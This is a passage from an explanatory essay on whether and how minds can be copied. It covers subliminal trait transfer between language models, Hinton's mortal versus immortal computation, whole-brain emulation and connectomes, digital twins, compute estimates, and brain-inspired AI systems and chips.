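Real networks are far more complicated, but Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found something similar inside two of them. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction, and the student learns the same shift. When they reset the student's activity along that direction to its original value, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The direction is specific to the model. Shifting OLMo, another open model, along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written with the same trait, presumably because the two models represent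 the same idea differently.

Later work has weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a starting point, although sharing one made a very large difference with number lists. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models from the Pythia family, some of which differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of the students gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any comparison model did, and among these the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19 per cent did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. The preference also passed weakly between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs.

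When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, the preference passed between different models about as well as between identical ones. This was partly because the probabilities included those of the animal names. When Tang and colleagues left these names out of the training, the preference barely passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

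Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. They trained a Qwen student that was told in its instructions that it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 97.9 per cent of its answers when tested with the same instructions, and in 0.9 per cent when told it was Qwen. They found no effect when they retrained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion is too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect by retraining all the weights of a small Pythia model.

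Much of this evidence concerns preferences for animals, which are simple traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried to pass on a skill. They made a tiny network with 420 random weights that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a Qwen model on 50,000 examples of what it does. The Qwen model's predictions accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the tiny network's outputs. This is a very good imitation, but the score does not show whether the Qwen model goes through the same steps as the tiny network.

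Then they had this model write word lists and answer general instructions, removed everything to do with numbers or the task, and trained a second copy of Qwen, the student, on the result. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each point, it accounted for 38 per cent of the variation, compared with 27 per cent for a straight-line formula fitted directly to the examples. When it learned only from the words the teacher had chosen, it accounted for none, though it did learn to answer with four numbers. Simpler skills passed through text alone. When the teacher was good at counting letters, its student improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, against the teacher's 95.2.

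These experiments suggest that human writing carries little of the brain's inner workings into an LLM by this hidden route. A person and an LLM share neither starting weights nor a design. A text also contains only the words its writer chose, without the probabilities of the words they might have used instead. LLMs make up for this by training on vast amounts of text that openly displays the skills they need to learn, but that is ordinary imitation, which doesn't require the learner to use the same method as the writer.

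### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton contrasts two ways of computing to explain why AI can be duplicated and people cannot. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he says that a digital computer keeps software separate from hardware. The same model can therefore run on physically different machines, which makes it "immortal". In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he adds that the model's connection strengths can survive even if all the hardware is destroyed, as long as they are stored somewhere.

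This is expensive, because every chip must be precise enough to give practically the same results as every other. The alternative is analogue hardware, in which a weight might be the electrical conductance of a tiny component, and multiplying by it is done by letting a current flow. No two components are identical, so the network has to learn to work with the quirks of its own hardware.

Suppose a component has only 90 per cent of the effect its setting specifies, so when the network learns a setting of 2, the effect is 1.8. On a second chip, where the matching component has 110 per cent of the specified effect, the same setting has an effect of 2.2. Errors like this in billions of places would ruin the copy. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because what the network has learned dies with the hardware. Brains are mortal in this sense. According to *The Predictive Forward-Forward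 Algorithm* (2023), which proposes a learning rule suited to mortal computation, giving up easy copying to millions of machines could save a great deal of energy.

A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only through distillation, in which another computer mimics its outputs. People do the same when they teach. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process" and estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. A trillion 16-bit weights hold 16 trillion bits, equivalent to 160 billion sentences. Someone speaking one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 25,000 years to say them all.

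The comparison is crude, because not every stored bit is knowledge and a sentence can tell a listener far more than 100 bits if it draws on what they already know. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton uses a smaller figure, about a trillion bits for a trillion connections, which would be 10 billion sentences. But the 100 million words a child has heard by age 12 amount to perhaps 10 million sentences, a thousandth of even that smaller number.

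Identical copies can also learn separately and pool the results. Each copy computes a change to each weight from different data, and then all of them apply the average change. If one copy would raise a weight by 0.03 and another would lower it by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. This works only because the same weight does the same job in both copies. Two people can't average their synapses, because no synapse in one brain corresponds to a particular synapse in the other. Two LLMs that started from different random weights have the same problem, even if they behave alike.

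Hinton had long believed that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalls realising that copying and sharing gave digital AI something much better than brains have. He also thinks that AIs understand language much as people do, but his point about copying doesn't depend on this. A digital chess program is easy to copy even though it thinks nothing like a person, and a machine that thought exactly like a person would be hard to copy if it ran on analogue hardware.

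A physicist writing in OhmyNews (*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*) objects that Hinton makes the way AI copies share what they learn sound too perfect. Stored weights can be identical, but running copies can differ slightly because chips round numbers and schedule work differently. Released models also don't learn as they talk to people. Both points are correct, and they weaken the idea that millions of chatbots instantly learn from each other's conversations. They matter less during training, when developers already combine weight changes from many chips and small rounding differences do little harm.

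### Reading out analogue weights

The other half of Hinton's contrast, that analogue knowledge must die with its hardware, is less secure. *Hinton* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Hinton used the argument to dismiss mind uploading. The post responds that engineers could scan an analogue chip, transfer its settings to a new one and correct the remaining errors with distillation. The copy would not be exact, because it would lack small details of the original hardware, but it should be better than distillation alone could achieve.

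Engineers could also measure what each weight does instead of reading its setting. In the example above, sending a signal of 1 through the component and nothing through its neighbours gives 1.8 at the other end. A setting of about 1.64 reproduces that effect on the second chip, since 1.64 × 1.1 is roughly 1.8. At a million measurements a second, measuring a trillion weights would take about 12 days. Engineers could then store the results digitally, and the network would no longer be mortal.

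This works only if the chip has enough connections to read and set the components deep inside it, and those connections use up some of the space and energy savings that made analogue hardware attractive. Whether a designed machine is mortal therefore depends largely on how much of those savings its designers will give up. Nobody designed the brain to be read, and its synapses are too small and numerous to probe one by one in a living person, so copying what it has learned would have to begin with a scan of the tissue.

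## Copying a particular brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how engineers might copy a person's brain by scanning it. First, they would preserve the brain and image it in enough detail to see the neurons and the synapses between them. Next, software would turn the images into a model of the neurons, their types and their connections. Finally, a computer would run the model, linked to a simulated body and surroundings so that it had something to sense and act on.

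The plan is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand the brain's algorithm. Someone who knew only what a transistor does could copy a chess computer transistor by transistor and end up with a machine that played chess, even if they knew nothing about its program. To copy a brain the same way, they would need a list of its parts and the rules by which neighbouring parts affect one another.

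The blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009) summarises the assumptions behind emulating a particular brain. There must be some level of detail at which a model that gets the parts right also gets everything at higher levels right. People must understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them, and computers must be able to do the calculations. Sandberg and Bostrom expected attempts at emulation to test these assumptions.

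The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes and effects behind them, at a chosen level of detail. This is close to the difference between weak and strong equivalence. The report gives the example of an LLM trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer very well. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the LLM would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the real memory or nothing.

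### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. To make one, neuroscientists chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result shows which neurons connect and where, but that isn't enough to build a working model.

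Copying a particular brain requires knowing the strength of each synapse, which electron microscopy does not measure. Researchers can estimate it from anatomy. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex. Two neurons joined by twenty synapses also presumably affect each other more than two joined by five.

The model also needs the chemical state of the tissue. Electron microscopy reveals little about which receptors a synapse has, or about the signalling molecules that drift between neurons outside synapses. Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signal flow often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because some signals travelled outside the synapses.

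A copy would also need the rules by which synapses change. A connectome captures one moment, and without those rules a copied person might remember their past but could not form lasting new memories.

To copy a brain, engineers may not need to know how it adds 36 and 59, but they do need to know how its neurons and synapses work, in more detail than anyone does now. They also need measurements that the scan doesn't provide.

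### Worm, fly and mouse

Researchers can best find out how much of the missing information matters by studying animals with small nervous systems. These counts come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the one for mouse synapses, which assumes that the whole brain is as densely connected as the mapped part.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 5,000 between neurons | All of it, in several animals |
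| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | More than 50 million | The whole brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Perhaps 200 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent |
| Human | About 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent |

The worm is a difficult case for people who believe in emulation. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand, but nobody can yet simulate everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that can crawl but can't learn or find its way by smell. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the neurons in detail and steers a virtual body towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its developers could not get the properties of the synapses from the wiring diagram, so they adjusted them until the model's activity resembled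 recordings from real worms.

This is partly because the tools for recording and stimulating many of the worm's neurons at once are recent, and no large recording yet covers 90 per cent of them. The worm also relies heavily on chemical signals that a connectome omits. Its genome encodes more than 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them.

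The worms also differ from one another. White's diagram combined parts of several animals, and later comparisons found that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Since such worms behave much alike, typical worm behaviour probably doesn't depend on the exact wiring. This should make a typical worm easier to simulate, but copying a particular one would require a map of that worm.

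Simulating the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which had taken about 33 person-years of human correction, and a connectome of a male's entire brain and nerve cord followed in 2025. Philip Shiu, who is also one of the authors of the 2025 survey, worked with colleagues to turn the female's connectome into a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that incoming signals push up or down and that otherwise leaks back to a resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires. The push that one neuron gives another is

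push = sign × n × W

Here n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and the sign is positive if the sender excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. W is the same for all 50 million synapses. If W were 0.3 millivolts, a neuron with 20 excitatory synapses onto another would raise the second neuron's voltage by 6 millivolts, and one with 5 inhibitory synapses would lower it by 1.5 millivolts.

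The researchers fitted only one number, W. They set it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons were stimulated, a neuron that extends its feeding tube fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The model's predictions then matched experiments in 91 per cent of 164 comparisons, mostly on feeding and grooming. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

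This is the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram can yield a brain's function without anyone first working out its algorithm. The tests suited the method, though, because feeding and grooming rely on short neural pathways whose output depends mostly on which neurons excite which. Unlike in a living fly, neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, and synapses don't change with experience. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a scan could capture what an animal has learned, as copying a person would require.

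In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in that cortex while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare what a neuron connects to with what it does. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small part of its work. By January 2025 they had corrected about 1,700 axons.

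### The distance to a human brain

The largest human sample is about the same size. Surgeons removed it from a patient's temporal cortex during an operation for epilepsy, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024. The map contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses and takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). People had fully checked 104 of the cells when it was published. Mapping a whole human brain would take more than a million times as much storage and, at current speeds, about 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade.

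The cost of mapping a brain may fall quickly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 survey, recalls a 2023 estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with human correction alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. He now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue in a polymer until they can trace its connections with a light microscope, label neurons with combinations of proteins that work like barcodes, and use AI for much of the correction. But nobody has used these methods together on an entire mouse brain.

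Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same estimate, but the two forecasts are not independent because both describe the same survey, which an Allen Institute scientist helped write.

More money would not remove every obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record all the neurons in a living human brain. They propose learning how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour in worms, fish and flies, then applying this to a scan of a larger brain. The plan is sensible, but it will work only if the same relationships hold in people.

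### Digital twins predict a brain without copying it

Neuroscientists usually use "digital twin" to mean a model fitted to recordings so that it predicts how a brain will respond. Like many projects that people describe as copies of the brain, it isn't designed to copy one.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues built a model of the mouse visual cortex from 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, without using a wiring diagram. Their network has a shared core, trained on data from eight mice, and smaller parts that link the core to each animal's neurons. It predicted responses to new images better than networks trained separately for each mouse. Since the core is the same for every animal, it can't be a copy of any one mouse's circuits.

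Digital twins of people are much coarser. A study of 6,986 people, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, modelled each brain as 90 connected regions and tuned the model until its simulated fMRI signal matched the person's. On average, each region represents well over a hundred million neurons. Tuning the model to each person improved the fit by 12 per cent over group averages, which may help researchers study dementia, but a model this coarse could not hold a person's memories.

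On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a far larger effort, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, around 140 hours each, and train an AI model on the recordings, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding a new area of mental life. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions that test their memory, and describe what they experienced. Researchers record them with a very strong MRI scanner, which shows where activity occurs, and with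 MEG, which shows when.

The Transmitter reported doubts about whether the project would be useful or feasible. Nine days later, its article *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. Psychologists have had much the same argument about Centaur.

A more basic limit on copying someone this way is that even a good MRI scanner averages over many thousands of neurons at each point, so countless different arrangements of synapses would fit the project's 140 hours of data. The models that best predict brain responses may not need much information about the individual. According to IBM's *The brain in the machine*, Meta's TRIBE v2, a model trained on many people's brain recordings, can sometimes predict responses in people it has no data on.

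*Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, from The Brighter Side of News, covers a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. Zhang sets a higher standard for a true twin, which would represent one living person and change as that person changed. The review concludes that measurement limits such a twin more than computing power does.

### How much computing power an emulation needs

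Nobody knows how much detail a copy of a brain would need, so estimates of the computing power required vary enormously. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second for a human brain. El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, can do about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. It could run more than a thousand brains if the lowest estimate is right, but one brain would need more than 500 billion such machines if the highest is.

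The computing power needed also depends heavily on the method. Simulations typically update every synapse 10,000 times a second. For 150 trillion synapses, that is roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁸ updates a second, which would take nearly all of El Capitan's capacity even at one operation per update. But a synapse needs little updating until a signal arrives. If signals arrive four times a second on average, a program that updates synapses only then needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ updates a second.

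Memory can be a tighter limit than computing speed. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as many operations a second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only about 540 times as much memory.

Lu and colleagues have simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each region and the odds of connections between regions, but they had no wiring diagram to work from, so the network is not a copy of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think the largest AI computing clusters could run a human-scale model with moderately simple neurons. Their estimates leave out the lasting changes in synapses that memory requires and most of the brain's chemistry.

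### Whether the brain's material matters

Chirimuuta (2026) argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that if an emulation had to include that chemistry, the resources required would probably rule it out.

Many philosophers hold that computation doesn't depend on its medium, since the same program can run on silicon or on Tinkertoys. Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, focuses more on what people could build than on what is possible in principle. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for all its known abilities and that people could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material. A laptop meets this standard, but she thinks a brain does not.

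Her argument starts with the resources that signalling uses. If you signal with your arm and only up and down count, each signal carries one bit. If your audience can tell 16 angles apart, each signal carries four. The angles let you send more information with the same arm, but you can't transfer that code to a lamp that is either on or off.

Neurons take a lot of resources to build and run, so evolution favoured brains that got as much signalling as possible out of their cells' physical and chemical properties. A digital computer uses only whether a voltage stands for 0 or 1, and it needs energy for fans and other measures that keep its material's other properties from interfering. Chirimuuta concludes that the brain processes that matter for thinking can't be cleanly separated from those that keep the cells alive. A description that captured all human abilities would have to include much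 of the chemistry, which would take far too much computation to simulate. She therefore thinks that human-like AI is not feasible on digital hardware, though some alien form of intelligence may be.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson defends the older view. She accepts that the physical properties of neurons affect how a brain computes, but argues that computing still means implementing a formal system, which could run in another material. Chirimuuta answers that this is an empty reassurance if the copy would need a data centre the size of Asia. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks the success of artificial networks in modelling the visual system suggests that the material matters little. But those models capture only some of what the visual system does, and they can predict its activity well without following the same steps.

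Chirimuuta has more trouble answering the objection that a model may be able to summarise the details a cell depends on. A synapse contains many kinds of molecule, but its size alone predicts much of its strength. Evolution favours efficiency, which explains why brains exploit their chemistry, but it doesn't follow that each chemical detail affects thought separately. Neurons are also noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that an emulation could differ from the original by as much as the brain varies between repetitions of the same event. By that standard, an emulation could ignore any detail whose effects are lost in the noise. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail they can leave out. She cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of a piece of cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

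The argument is also incomplete because, as Chirimuuta says, someone still needs to estimate how much computing it would take to simulate the chemical signals in a circuit along with the electrical ones. Until then, nobody can tell whether the obstacle is today's electricity supply or a physical limit. If a digital copy needed 100,000 times the brain's 20 watts, it would use 2 megawatts, roughly what one large computing cluster uses now. Today's electricity supply could support one such copy, but a million of them would take about half of the world's electricity.

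## AI built on ideas from the brain

Most brain-inspired AI starts from an idea about how the brain works, whereas an emulation would reproduce the brain's parts without anyone understanding the algorithm. Designers build the idea into a program or a chip and leave out the rest of the brain. The idea may concern the system's overall plan, how it stores knowledge, a small circuit or the hardware.

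### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes wants to understand the plan of the whole brain, mainly because he expects someone to copy it. He thinks the brain is a model-based reinforcement learner. Such a system learns a model of the world, uses it to predict where its actions would lead, and favours the ones it expects to be rewarding. Nobody has built the version he has in mind. In outline, deciding to have lunch would go like this:

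1. The world model, which Byrnes places mainly in the cortex, produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the kitchen and make a sandwich".
2. A learned critic, which he places largely in the striatum, predicts from experience how rewarding this will be.
3. The steering subsystem, which the genome largely specifies, combines the prediction with what it senses directly, such as hunger, and sends out a reward signal.
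4. If the signal is good, the thought persists and the muscles act on it. If it is bad, another thought takes its place.
5. The world model corrects itself towards what happened, and the critic corrects itself towards the reward that came.

An LLM normally stops doing anything like step 5 when its developers release it. Most of its ability comes from imitating text, whereas a brain-like AGI could work out new skills by trying things and keeping what works.

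In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, but he indicates some of his reasons. People can build a company to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no outside help. If people were like current AI, he writes, they could do narrow parts of the job, but angels would have to keep assigning the tasks. He thinks LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers make up for it with huge amounts of computing and engineering. His evidence that such a core exists is the human brain, a single design that has produced farming, science and rockets.

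The brain proves that some algorithm can do these things, but LLMs might still do them in another way. The brain is also weak evidence that the algorithm is simple. Byrnes infers simplicity partly from the small size of the genome, but the genome's 750 megabytes would hold about 19 million lines of code at 40 characters a line, far more than it takes to specify how an LLM learns. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, so less of it is available for the brain, but that still leaves room for a very complicated algorithm.

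Byrnes explained why nobody had found the core yet by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved, and he suggested that its proof might turn out to be elegant once found. The comparison has aged badly, because in November 2026 a mathematician working with an LLM proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines. A short proof may still exist, and proving a theorem suits an LLM better than running a company does, because a computer can check every step. Still, anyone who had judged the limits of LLMs by what they could do in 2025 would have been wrong about this problem.

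### Planning on a cognitive map

A cognitive map is the brain's record of how places, experiences or the steps of a task connect. Wolfgang Maass of Graz University of Technology and colleagues in China and Italy built a planner around this idea and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. According to Columbus Post, Maass wanted to reproduce the brain's way of solving hard problems on a simple chip, without a deep neural network or an LLM. In early tests, the planner solved new problems, and the researchers found its decisions comparatively easy to interpret.

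A simpler planner, which Maass published with Christoph Stöckl and Yukun Yang in 2024, shows how a map can do this. Every situation gets a point on the map and every action gets an arrow, all random to begin with. Learning and planning then work as follows, in a version with only two dimensions:

1. The planner is at (0, 0) and tries the action "east", whose arrow is (0.4, 0.2). It therefore predicts that it will arrive at (0.4, 0.2).
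2. The situation it reaches has the point (1, 0), so the prediction is off by (0.6, −0.2).
3. It corrects the arrow by half of this error and moves the point back by the other half. Both become (0.7, 0.1), and the prediction would now be right.
4. After much exploring, the arrows settle down. Suppose east is now (1, 0) and north is (0, 1), and the goal is at (3, 1).
5. The planner scores each action by how well its arrow points towards the goal. From (0, 0), east scores 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, north scores 1, west −3 and south −1, so it goes east. If something blocks the way east, it goes north.

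Maass's group used a planner that represents situations as points on a map and heads straight for the goal. On a flat map, this can lead into a dead end, so the group used maps with many more dimensions, in which situations that are many steps apart tend to end up far apart. A new goal is a new point on the map, so the planner needs no further training to pursue it. Each correction during learning uses only the error at hand, which a synapse could plausibly do, so the method avoids backpropagation.

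The planner is based on the general idea of a map from neuroscience, and there is good evidence that brains have something similar. There is much less evidence that people choose their next step by comparing arrows, so the planner's success is better evidence that maps are useful than that people plan this way.

### Circuits from the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain research company Numenta, based his "thousand brains" theory on Mountcastle's cortical columns. In this theory, each column learns complete models of objects, and the columns vote on what is there. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has built a program called Monty on this principle.

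Suppose Monty uses three simulated fingers to identify a mug. Each finger feeds one learning module, the program's equivalent of a column, and the module stores each object as a set of features at particular positions. The first finger touches a curved wall, which fits a mug, a bowl and a vase. The finger then moves four centimetres to the right, and its module calculates where that would be on each candidate. The finger touches a handle there, which fits only the mug. Meanwhile, the modules exchange lists of the objects that still fit, so three fingers can often identify the mug in fewer movements than one.

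Monty can learn a new object without forgetting old ones, because it stores a separate model of each object. Researchers have mostly used it to recognise a few dozen household objects, so nobody knows whether the approach extends to language or reasoning. The biology is also uncertain, since anatomists have not found a standard column. Monty could be a good design even if Hawkins is wrong about the cortex.

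A model from Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University stays much closer to the biology. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes how Anand Pathak, Richard Granger and colleagues built it from small circuits that imitate real ones. In one circuit, excitatory neurons that receive visual input compete by driving inhibitory neurons, which silence other excitatory neurons. The researchers gave the model a task that lab animals had already done, sorting patterns of dots into two categories. It learned with almost the same erratic progress as the animals and showed very similar neural activity, though it had not been trained on animal data. Using the model, the team also found a group of neurons with counterintuitive activity that they had overlooked in their recordings.

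This is better evidence of a shared procedure than Centaur's success, because Centaur was trained on the kind of data it then predicted. But the evidence comes from one simple task, and the team revised the design repeatedly until it satisfied constraints known from real brains. Some team members have founded a company that plans to use such models to develop drugs, not to build a more capable AI.

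### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip imitates how the brain physically computes. Its artificial neurons add up incoming signals and fire when the total crosses a threshold, and the chip stores each connection strength close to where it is used. In The Transmitter's podcast *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), the physicist Mihai Petrovici discusses how this approach could speed up AI and brain simulations and reduce their energy use.

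Part of the saving in neuromorphic chips comes from computing only when neurons fire. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons connects to all 1,000 neurons in the next layer. An ordinary graphics chip normally multiplies all one million weights. If 2 per cent of the neurons fire in a time step, a neuromorphic chip handles 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 signals. But such a network often needs many time steps to reach an answer, and after 50 steps it has handled a million signals. The saving therefore depends on keeping both the activity and the number of steps low.

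Intel introduced Hala Point in 2024. It has 1,152 such chips with room for 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. At its maximum, it uses 130 times as much power as the brain for about a seventy-fifth as many neurons, though it can run its neurons faster than living ones. Maass is working with Intel and an American start-up to put brain-like algorithms on chips.

Progress in neuromorphic hardware would not by itself bring AI's algorithm closer to the brain's. An LLM running on a neuromorphic chip would still be an LLM, and engineers could simulate the Dartmouth model on an ordinary chip.

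### Flourish and the "core algorithm"

The largest commercial investment in finding the brain's algorithm has gone to Flourish, a start-up led by Thomas Reardon, who helped create Internet Explorer. In June 2026 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that about a fifth came from Bezos. Flourish maps real neurons and their connections to find the brain's "core algorithm", and plans a system called Cortex AI that would run on 20 to 50 watts. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) notes that the company had not yet shown a working system to match its ambitions, and that the brain may not have a single core algorithm.

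According to Flourish, a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain. That is true of a card drawing 600 watts and a brain using 20, but the comparison ignores how much work each does. A card can serve many people at once, and by Google's figures a typical text question to Gemini takes less energy than a brain uses in a minute. The target of 20 to 50 watts for Cortex AI means little until Flourish says what the system will do with that power, because a phone can already run a small LLM on less.

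The closest thing to a published test of the approach is *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a co-founder of Flourish and an employee of one of its investors, Catalio Capital. The researchers took the connectome of a fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, and used it unchanged as the middle of a network. Signals enter through 430 sensory neurons, circulate through the fixed wiring, and leave through 218 output neurons. Training changes only the parts of the network that send signals into the fly's neurons and read signals out.

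On chess puzzles, the network found the full solution about 60 per cent of the time after training on 10,000 games, and 63 per cent after training on a hundred times as many. Yu and colleagues call the first result "nearly 10x better than any size transformer", a comparison of accuracy after little training, not of energy use. It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the fly's wiring. The network's input stage received the board as a diagram with a link for every potential move, marked as legal or not and as a capture or not, while the transformers received the position as a line of characters and had to learn how the pieces move. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the chess test with random wiring in place of the fly's, which would have shown how much the connectome added.

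The image tests used a better control, a network with a fixed random middle layer. The network with the fly's wiring did modestly better, recognising 98 per cent of handwritten digits against the control's 97, and 58 per cent of small colour photographs against 52.

A network that is efficient in one respect may be wasteful in another. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network modelled on the fly's visual system that recognised 99.34 per cent of handwritten digits with 80,608 weights, while ResNet18, a standard vision network, has about 11 million. But the fly-derived models needed more arithmetic than ResNet18, and arithmetic uses energy. The task is also easy, since LeNet-5, a network from 1998, got about 99 per cent with some 60,000 weights.

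Flapping Airplanes, like Flourish, promises AI that needs fewer resources. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the start-up raised $1 billion in October to train models with less data and computing, and that part of its work is rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Efficiency gains from rewriting that software would not be evidence about how the brain works.

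### What AI has taken from the brain

LeNet-5 is partly based on ideas from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in a small part of the scene, and others that respond to the same edge over a slightly larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with a similar hierarchy in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related design with backpropagation in 1989.

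The result was the convolutional network, which slides a small filter across an image to detect the same pattern at every position. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights and fits into a 28 × 28 image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. Giving each position its own connections to the whole image would take 576 × 784 = 451,584 weights. The local filters and the hierarchy came from the brain, but backpropagation did not. Neither did using the same 25 weights at every position, since no known mechanism keeps separate synapses identical.

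In reinforcement learning, the influence ran both ways. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' work on how animals learn when they developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. Recordings of dopamine neurons later turned out to match the algorithm, which helped neuroscientists interpret the brain. The match is more impressive because nobody had designed the algorithm to fit those recordings.

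### Finding out which part does the work

A system with a brain-inspired part may succeed for reasons unrelated to that part. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025, is a clear example. Its designers were inspired by brain regions that work at different speeds. A fast module takes several steps on the details, then a slow module updates the overall plan and the fast one starts again. The model has only 27 million weights, but it solved about 40 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which require working out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, and did better than some far larger LLMs.

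ARC Prize, which runs the test, analysed the model in August 2025. The model scored 32 per cent on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles, still very good for its size. But performance hardly changed when the analysts replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Much of the success came from a loop that had received little attention, in which the model improves its own answer over several rounds. Training with one round of improvement instead of none raised the score by 13 percentage points. Two months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung kept the loop, replaced the two modules with a single network of 7 million weights, and reached about 45 per cent on the public puzzles.

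People also revise their answers, so the loop may resemble something in human thinking. But the system's success did not come from the part its designers modelled on the brain.

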